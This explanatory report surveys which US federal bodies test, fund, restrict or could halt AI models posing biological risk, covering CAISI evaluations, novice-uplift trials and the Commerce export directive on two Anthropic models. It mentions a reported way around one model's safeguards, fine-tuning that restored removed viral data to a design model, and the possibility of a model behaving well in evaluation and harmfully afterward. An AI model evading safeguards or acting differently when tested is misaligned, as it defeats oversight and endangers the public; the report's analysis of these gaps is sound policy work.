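# Federal responsibility for AI biosafety and misuse in the United States, and the gaps that remain

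## What does federal responsibility for AI and biological risk mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can help people do biology, and a small part of biology is dangerous. The United States divides responsibility for managing that danger among several federal agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI models. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires laboratories to register before they hold certain pathogens and toxins. The National Institutes of Health and other funders set conditions on research money. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports, the Federal Bureau of Investigation investigates crimes, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) writes government-wide research policy.

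Congress never designed these powers as a set. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), as of mid-November 2026 the country had no overarching law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond those of the Select Agent Program, and no federal statute gave any agency broad authority over AI. Asking who is responsible therefore means asking which agency can act, against whom, at what point between an AI model and an outbreak, and what happens if the other party refuses.

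### Biosafety, biosecurity and two kinds of AI tool

Biosafety practices, such as protective equipment and training, prevent accidental infection or release during biological work. Biosecurity measures, such as locks and background checks, prevent theft, deliberate misuse or deliberate release of biological agents. Most of the debate about AI and biological risk concerns biosecurity, but a well-meaning beginner who follows a chatbot's bad advice in the lab creates a biosafety problem that rules aimed at terrorists do not address.

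The AI tools come in two kinds. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns from and produces mostly text. An LLM is called an agent when developers connect it to other software and let it carry out a task with many steps. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models, and a few companies make nearly all of them.

Biological design tools learn from biological data to predict or design proteins, genes or genomes. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute said in August 2026 that two such models had helped compose complete, functional genomes, 16 of which became viruses that infect bacteria, not people. According to the article, general AI improves with massive computing power and data, whereas a fairly small model can do impressive design work if trained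 on good biological data. A rule that identifies dangerous models by the computing power used to train them would therefore miss many design tools. Some models of both kinds are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, and the developer cannot take them back.

Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND (2026), who previously built up the government's capacity to evaluate AI models, sorts the risks into three. A model may make it easier to acquire a biological weapon, help someone get around the controls on materials, or make possible a design that does not exist in nature. Chatbots and agents matter most for the first risk and design tools for the third, though this division is becoming less clear. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks that need both biology and programming, and found that leading models already match or exceed human experts.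 One older OpenAI model wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot.

### From a model to harm

Between an AI model and a sick patient lie several stages, and different people control each of them. First comes the model, which a company or a university trains and offers to users. A user then gets a design out of it, which may be a plan or a genetic sequence. Up to this point everything is in silico research, meaning that it happens entirely on a computer. The third stage is ordered material. Most people who need synthetic DNA buy it from a commercial supplier, who may check the order and the customer before making anything (synthesis screening). Laboratory work follows, in a building that has an owner and often a federal grant. Then comes release, by accident or on purpose, and finally response, when health agencies detect and contain an outbreak and investigators look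 for its source. (Release here means the escape of an organism. When a company releases a model, that belongs to the first stage.)

Not every route to harm includes all six. A thief who takes a sample from a freezer skips the first three, and most laboratory accidents don't involve AI.

Federal rules about biology mostly begin at the physical stages. For example, the government's July 2026 research policy does not cover purely computational work unless an entity of concern takes part, according to the Congressional Research Service. A reasonable argument for this is that a sequence is only a prediction until someone makes and tests it, and many such predictions will fail. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, has warned that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools would not detect. If so, a failure at the design stage also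 weakens the check at the supplier. Guerra, at RAND, proposes layering nine mitigations along the whole path, on the assumption that an attacker can get past any one of them.

### Six kinds of federal power

The federal government can act on these stages in six ways, which differ a good deal in force.

| Kind of power | Whom it binds | What backs it | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory regulation | Anyone who does the regulated activity, whoever pays for it | Fines, loss of registration, sometimes prison | Congress; the agency can amend its own rules within the statute |
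| Funding condition | Those who accept the federal money | Loss of present or future funding | The executive branch, unless Congress wrote the condition into law |
| Export control | Exporters, and foreign parties who pass on controlled American items | Fines, prison, loss of export privileges | BIS can change the rules; Congress can repeal the act behind them |
| Criminal law | Everyone within American jurisdiction | Prison and fines | Congress |
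| Executive policy | Federal agencies, and outsiders only through them | Discipline inside the government | The sitting President or the next one |
| Voluntary agreement | Those who sign | Bad publicity, loss of cooperation | Any party, usually at any time |

Statutory regulation is the strongest of these for prevention because it applies to everyone before anything has gone wrong. The main biological example is the Select Agent Program, which covers only the agents and toxins on its list. Criminal law also applies to everyone, and federal law punishes developing a biological agent for use as a weapon with up to life in prison. But prosecutors have to prove what the accused knew or intended, so criminal law is poorly suited to dealing with carelessness. It also sets no standards for how a laboratory or an AI company should work.

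Export controls can restrict foreign companies that no American health agency could regulate, but they do little to restrict an American using an American model within the United States.

Much of what people call federal biosecurity policy consists of funding conditions. On 5 November 2026, the White House released a national policy on synthesis screening. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy requires recipients of federal life-sciences money to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. A start-up funded only by venture capital has no such duty. The policy places its obligations on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models.

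That screening policy is also an executive policy, since the White House wrote it and carries it out through grants. Such policies can be short-lived. The government published a policy on dangerous pathogen research in 2024, a new President ordered OSTP to revise or replace it, and the replacement appeared in July 2026. A university that had built its compliance office around the 2024 policy had to start again.

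Voluntary agreements govern most of what happens at the model stage. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI published a framework, which it wrote and can change itself, for assessing and reducing several kinds of risk, including biological weapons.

### How much do AI models help?

Whether any of these powers needs strengthening depends heavily on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task compared with the other resources that person has. A chatbot that recites a textbook, for example, gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, biological attacks are very rare, partly because the few people who want to commit one seldom have the expertise, and the concern is that widely available AI might supply it.

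LLMs appear to help novices a great deal on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the internet, and found that the LLM users were 4.16 times more accurate across eight sets of tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts this figure with much weaker results from physical laboratories. There is similar evidence from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions from the non-profit SecureBio. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, novices with LLMs scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% with no human involved. The gap between the last two results suggests that novices get only a fraction of what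 a model can do, though part of it may come from differences between the models.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested in a physical laboratory whether LLMs help novices do biology work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had safety training and a well-equipped laboratory but no guidance on how to do the tasks. The models ran without their safety classifiers (the filters that block dangerous requests), so the trial measured what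 the models could contribute, not how well the companies' safeguards worked.

Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main endpoint. Chance easily explains the difference (P = 0.759). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The LLM group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers later pooled all the tasks in a post hoc statistical model and estimated that LLM access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so access may have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially.

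This is the best evidence available, but it is thin. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' transcripts and notebooks, found that the models helped so little only partly because text cannot convey hands-on skill. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing any bench work. Sixty people in the LLM group requested materials, and the original coding had 56 of them choosing correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 went on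 to use a combination that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded (41%), a respectable rate for beginners. Much of the failure had happened at a step that needs no manual skill, and the models had often given wrong advice there.

Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. That prediction is plausible, but the same kind of evidence, better advice on a screen, overstated the models' usefulness before the 2025 trial. Some of the people who chose the wrong materials would surely have failed at the lab work anyway. As of early December 2026, no research group appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. Two new models came out while the 2025 participants were still at work, and the results appeared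 six months after the last session.

Sceptics also have an argument that does not depend on the quality of any one model. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that a weapon requires many steps to succeed in sequence. Seven steps with even odds each give less than a 1% chance overall, so help with one or two of them changes little. The arithmetic is right, but a model that multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at every step would raise the overall chance about tenfold, to roughly 8%. The dispute is therefore about how many steps a model improves, and Olvera thinks it mainly improves the planning. The laboratory trial gives her some support, since it showed no benefit on its three core tasks in combination. Forecasters also seem to think that laboratory skill is only one obstacle among several. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well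 Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

AI developers are more worried. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to the restatement in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence behind one of Anthropic's decisions, describes it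 as the point where a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise need.

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It later put Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the CB-1 category, with the same protections. In June, Anthropic had also judged that its more powerful Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but it called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

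Anthropic and the laboratory trial do not quite contradict each other, even though the trial's participants, mostly undergraduates in scientific fields, are close to the people whom CB-1 describes. The trial tested older models, and "treating" a model as CB-1 is a decision about which safeguards to apply, which a cautious company may make without proof of uplift. So the decision is weak evidence that the uplift is real. The tests are also Anthropic's own, and an outsider such as MCNAIR can check only what the company publishes.

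Evidence from actual use is even harder to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and the company said it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic considered the cases evidence of what the models can do, but not evidence that anyone would use that capability for a weapon. It banned the accounts and did not publicly identify the scientists.

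## Which federal bodies test AI models for dangerous capabilities?

AI companies run most of the tests for biological risk on their own models, so an independent check requires an outside body with access to those models. In the federal government, that body is mainly CAISI, which tests frontier models from five developers under voluntary agreements. Other agencies know more about pathogens or hold classified information about weapons, but on biology they mainly support work that CAISI leads. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the security agencies to set up their own testing process, which covers cyberattacks but not biology.

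### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, an office within NIST. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and officials said dropping the word "safety" reflected a new focus on innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The office's work may have changed less than the new name suggests. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to make CAISI permanent, said at a House hearing in early 2026 that it had "many of the same functions" under both administrations.

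Michael Kratsios, who directs OSTP, said at the same hearing that CAISI should concentrate on standards because that is what NIST does well. Standards can describe how to test a model, but finding out whether a particular model would help someone make a pathogen takes skilled testers and access to the model itself. By July, Kratsios was also telling Congress that CAISI needed resources for testing.

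The government gets access to companies' models through agreements with them. The institute announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports, and said it had renegotiated the two older agreements. The Commerce Department's announcement, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, attributes the new terms to directives from the Commerce Secretary and to the administration's AI Action Plan. The terms of access therefore changed because the president changed, without any action by Congress. Meta, which also trains frontier models, was not among the five companies.

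### How a biological evaluation runs

Testing begins when a developer gives CAISI access to a model. Under the May 2026 agreements, this can happen before the model's public release, and CAISI can continue testing afterward, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may supply a version with safeguards reduced or removed, which is especially useful in biology because a released model will refuse many of the questions testers most need to ask.

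*Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, published by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, recommends that CAISI decide what to test by starting from the worst outcomes, identifying which capabilities would contribute to them, and only then building tests for those capabilities. If the outcome is a pandemic, one such capability is troubleshooting failed experiments with viruses, and the Virology Capabilities Test measures something close to that. The guide warns against running dozens of expensive evaluations across every kind of biological misuse, which, according to the guide, companies are already largely doing. This advice makes sense for a small office, though it means that CAISI would knowingly leave testing for less catastrophic misuse to the developers.

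To judge uplift, testers also need a comparison, such as results from human experts or earlier models. Finally, they report their results. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published results from pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which covered biology among other subjects. CAISI has since published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. DeepSeek releases open-weight models, so CAISI could download them without asking the company.

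Tests give stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. A model that gives expert advice on a dangerous procedure has the capability, but a model that fails to do so may have been prompted badly or tested without the right software tools. Hopkins also suggests that someone could build a model that behaves well during an evaluation and harmfully afterwards.

Biological design tools are a larger gap. CAISI's five agreements are with companies known mainly for general-purpose models, while universities and non-profits build many of the design tools. Hopkins argues that a very small number of design tools pose risks comparable to those of frontier models and that CAISI should offer to evaluate them. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think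 tank, makes the same recommendation.

CSIS's account of Evo, a family of genome-design models from the Arc Institute and its partners, shows why such tests would be difficult. The developers removed harmful viral data from the training set as a safeguard, but users of the first Evo model showed that they could put such data back through fine-tuning (further training on a chosen dataset). Testing only the original model would have missed this. A useful evaluation of an open-weight design tool has to cover what the model could do after a competent user modifies it, which is much harder to determine than what the original can do.

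### What CAISI cannot do

CAISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, and no agency has broad statutory authority over AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added a section on AI to NIST's part of the US Code (reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack), but that section covers standards and measurement and gives NIST no power to demand a model for testing.

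CAISI has announced its agreements with developers but doesn't appear to have published their text, so outsiders can't tell who has the final say over publishing a report. No known law lets CAISI publish a developer's confidential results over its objection, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. A developer therefore probably has considerable control over what the public learns about a closed model. CAISI can publish much more freely about open-weight models, because it can test them without receiving anything in confidence.

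CAISI cannot block the release of a model. If its testers concluded that a new model would enable a biology student to produce a dangerous virus, they could warn the developer, the Commerce Secretary and the national security agencies. CAISI could do nothing more if the developer released the model anyway.

Voluntary testing is still useful because the government has classified knowledge about weapons that companies lack, and companies have good reason to want a warning before the public finds a problem. Its weakness is that careless or rushed developers can decline, while those with careful safety teams have reason to volunteer because they gain a second opinion and lose little.

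### Money, and the bill to make CAISI permanent

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This has to cover its work on cyber risks, foreign models and standards as well as biology. CSIS reported in 2025 that the administration had proposed cutting the budgets of NIST and CAISI. In July 2026, Kratsios told Obernolte that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", partly because people who can test frontier models can easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted to recruit them for temporary tours of duty.

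Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and provide $20 million a year. He has said CAISI will need closer to $100 million, ten times its present budget. When the House Science Committee debated the bill, he offered an amendment for the larger sum, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

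The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of the AI bills the committee had approved had reached the House floor. Obernolte said that the parts of his wider AI package could be combined into a single bill for a vote in December.

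H.R. 9363 does not appear to have had a floor vote by early December, and it lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Obernolte will be in the minority from January. The committee vote was unanimous, so a new version would probably find sponsors, but it would have to start the legislative process again.

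A statute would make CAISI much harder to close, even if it gave the office no new powers. The executive branch chose to create the office and has already renamed it and rewritten its agreements. Funding is less certain, because a bill like this authorises spending, but Congress has to appropriate the money separately.

### What presidents have ordered

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. The order required developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department what they were training and to share the results of their own safety tests. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President certain powers over industry for national defence. Until the department set its own thresholds, the requirement applied above 10^26 computing operations for most models and 10^23, a thousandth as much, for models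 trained mainly on biological sequences. The order did not require developers to submit models to government testers.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". Evo 2 appeared in February 2025, and Hopkins puts its training at 2.25 × 10^24 operations, more than twenty times the biological threshold. If the order had stayed in force a few more weeks, Evo 2's developers might have had to report their tests to the government.

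The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 addressed biological risk again. According to Hopkins, the plan gives CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers and with agencies that have expertise in biological risk. CAISI is also to build evaluations with national security agencies and research institutions and keep them up to date. The plan further calls for agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, and for CAISI to bring federal agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share what they have learned about evaluation. Most of these are good ideas, and Hopkins had recommended several of them. But the plan only directs agencies and places no duty on developers, who previously had to report their test results and are now invited to take part in tests.

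Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is narrower than its title suggests. It gives the main work on frontier models to the Treasury, the Department of War (formerly Defense) through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They must consult several others, including the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI.

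These agencies had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The process includes a threshold above which the NSA's director designates a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model qualifies and, if it does, can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Nothing in this section of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or pre-release approval.

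The order does not mention biology. A model that was excellent at virology but poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model, and a biological design tool almost certainly never would. The gap may be smaller in practice for general-purpose models. The strongest ones tend to be good at both, so the government may get early access to a biologically capable model because of its cyber skills. Even then, the order does not make anyone responsible for testing the model's biological capabilities.

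Thirty days would also be too short for a laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues, so testers would have to rely mainly on computer-based tasks.

Outsiders have had trouble learning how the framework works. The 60 days ran out in early August. On 9 September, a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models.

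### Homeland Security, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies

The Department of Homeland Security has done more analysis than testing. In a 2023 order, Biden asked it to assess how AI might affect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the report. The White House received the report in April 2024, and it became public in June, according to Axios' *DHS*. The office found that some chemical and biological AI models of the time often failed or gave false results, but that AI was also making it easier for both scientists and attackers to start experiments in designing new molecules.

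In an interview with FedScoop, *DHS official*, Mary Ellen Callahan, who then ran the office, explained why it focused on chemistry and biology. Information about both is widely available on the open internet, where AI models can learn from it, whereas much nuclear research is on closed or classified networks. The Energy Department therefore took on a separate, classified report on nuclear threats. Callahan said that the AI companies wanted to test for these risks but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

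Several of the report's recommendations would have addressed that problem. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* lists a standard framework for outside testing before release, and evaluation standards that use questions with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". The department also wanted testers who had passed background checks or held security clearances to be trained on specific threats. A shared threshold would be valuable because each company otherwise decides for itself how much dangerous help is too much. But FedScoop found the proposal unclear, and the report was not binding. Trump revoked the order behind the report seven months after the report was released.

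The report also listed the lack of an overarching legal framework for AI research as one of the main challenges. Callahan was less worried about this, arguing that spreading authority across the government could help because officials could then pursue a threat in several ways, such as through export controls, foreign investment rules or intellectual property law. That could work against a known culprit, but it doesn't help much with testing, where an agency needs access to a model before there is any culprit to pursue.

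The Energy Department's national laboratories have powerful computers and scientists cleared to work on weapons. According to Hopkins, the Action Plan calls for the department to help develop the science of evaluating models and to invest, with the National Science Foundation, in testbeds where developers can try out AI systems in secure conditions. Neither task gives the department authority over developers.

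The main link between these agencies and CAISI is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The AI Safety Institute set it up in November 2024 with members from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. This mixed membership is sensible because people who understand pathogens, weapons and AI seldom work in the same agency. CSIS suggested in 2025 that CAISI could use the taskforce to help evaluate biological design tools. Very little about the taskforce's biological work is public, so it is hard to say how much testing it has done.

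The Action Plan gives national security agencies a role in building evaluations and lists the intelligence community among the bodies that should recruit AI researchers. The NSA's published role under the June order is in cyber. If intelligence agencies also test models for biological risk, they have reason to keep that work secret, because good test questions would show an attacker which knowledge matters most. Such secrecy is defensible, but it means that neither Congress in public hearings nor independent scientists can judge whether the tests are any good.

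### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the companies wanted to give people "confidence that the technology works in the way we intended", according to *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (Gulf News).

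The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor could in principle examine how a company tests for biological risk, which would be better than the company assessing its own tests. The accord also includes Meta and Nvidia, which were not among CAISI's five partners in May. But a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law, and the accord gives CAISI no new right of access.

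On the same day, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that mainly changes vocabulary. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The new term has the same legal definition as the old one for now, so the change does not widen or narrow any agency's powers.

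Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces the post in full. The Force is meant to coordinate both the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI and its dealings with companies, consumers and other groups. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to the President and his chief of staff.

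The post mentions no staff, budget or power over companies. Trump had earlier said he would model the body on the Space Force, but Congress created the Space Force by statute and funds it every year. The four leaders keep the powers of their existing offices. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, doesn't need the new body's permission to pursue a company that deceives customers about its product. The Force has some practical influence, since other agencies are organising around it. The Justice Department announced its own task force in November and made it the department's main contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

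The Force's leaders include neither a health official nor the director of CAISI, and Trump's post does not mention biological risk. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Counting from the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027. Its leaders could use it to recommend that whoever tests models for biological risk get more than $10 million a year and the authority to test without a developer's permission, but the announcement does not require them to consider this.

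## Can any federal body stop the release of an AI model?

No federal agency has a standing power to approve or forbid the release of an AI model. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about exports, and within hours the company had switched off two of its models for all users worldwide. Concern about cyberattacks prompted the letter, but no federal action has come closer to halting a release, so it is the best guide to what the government could do about a model that posed biological risks.

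### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend software against attack.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a BIS licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to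 check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The reported concern was cyber misuse, after someone told the government of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Biological risk does not seem to have been a factor, even though Anthropic had said that same month that it found it unusually hard to judge whether Mythos 5 met its higher threshold for biological weapons.

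Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

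By then Anthropic had added a new safety classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, let it test their safeguards, and notify it promptly when someone finds a significant way around them. DW, citing Reuters, says Anthropic also promised to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments or circumstances changed.

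These promises bind only one company, and Congress wrote none of them. They are still a little firmer than CAISI's ordinary agreements, because a developer that leaves one of those loses some goodwill, while Anthropic could lose its models again if it broke these promises.

### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers under that act, let BIS tell a specific company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, through what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that these letters take effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new regulation, and that BIS had already used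 them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The act helps the government only if something is exported. Sending a model's weights (its trained parameters) to another country would probably count. Giving them to a foreign employee in California probably would too, under a rule that treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But ordinary users of Fable 5 never receive the weights, because they only send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers.

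BIS had long treated that kind of exchange as a service outside its rules. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026, the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

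The government could reply that access may leak some of the technology, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects that argument because a patient engineer can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that a model's answers could themselves count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. That theory has some force, but the letter required a licence for the two models and did not mention particular answers.

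The letter is also a poor fit for the regulation that Lutnick cited, which concerns military intelligence services in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. He applied it to every foreign national, including civilians from countries outside that set, such as Canada.

On the whole, the critics have the stronger argument about ordinary users. The dispute made no practical difference in June because Anthropic obeyed the order within hours. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. The controls were gone a week later, which may well have left the court nothing to decide. No ruling appears to have settled the question.

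A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed model weights from the list of controlled items, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Biden administration had added them in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced that control. The same rule restricts remote access by companies based in China and certain other countries to advanced American chips in data centres abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority, because BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its authority. The restriction covers chips and servers, so it doesn't settle whether a chat with a hosted model is an export, but it suggests that BIS no longer feels obliged to wait for Congress.

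BIS could probably write the same letter about biology with a stronger legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the act authorises such letters for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The regulations' section on chemical and biological weapons (15 C.F.R. § 744.4) applies to weapons programmes in any country, so a worldwide licence requirement would fit it more naturally than it fits a rule about certain countries' intelligence services. BIS would still have to show an unacceptable risk that someone would use the model for such weapons, and would face the argument that access is not an export.

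### What a licence letter cannot reach

The June directive affected Americans only because Anthropic had no way to tell them apart from foreign nationals. Citizens and permanent residents are not foreign nationals under the regulations, so Anthropic was free to keep serving them. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey an identical letter and keep its model running for most people in the United States, even if the model taught beginners to grow a virus.

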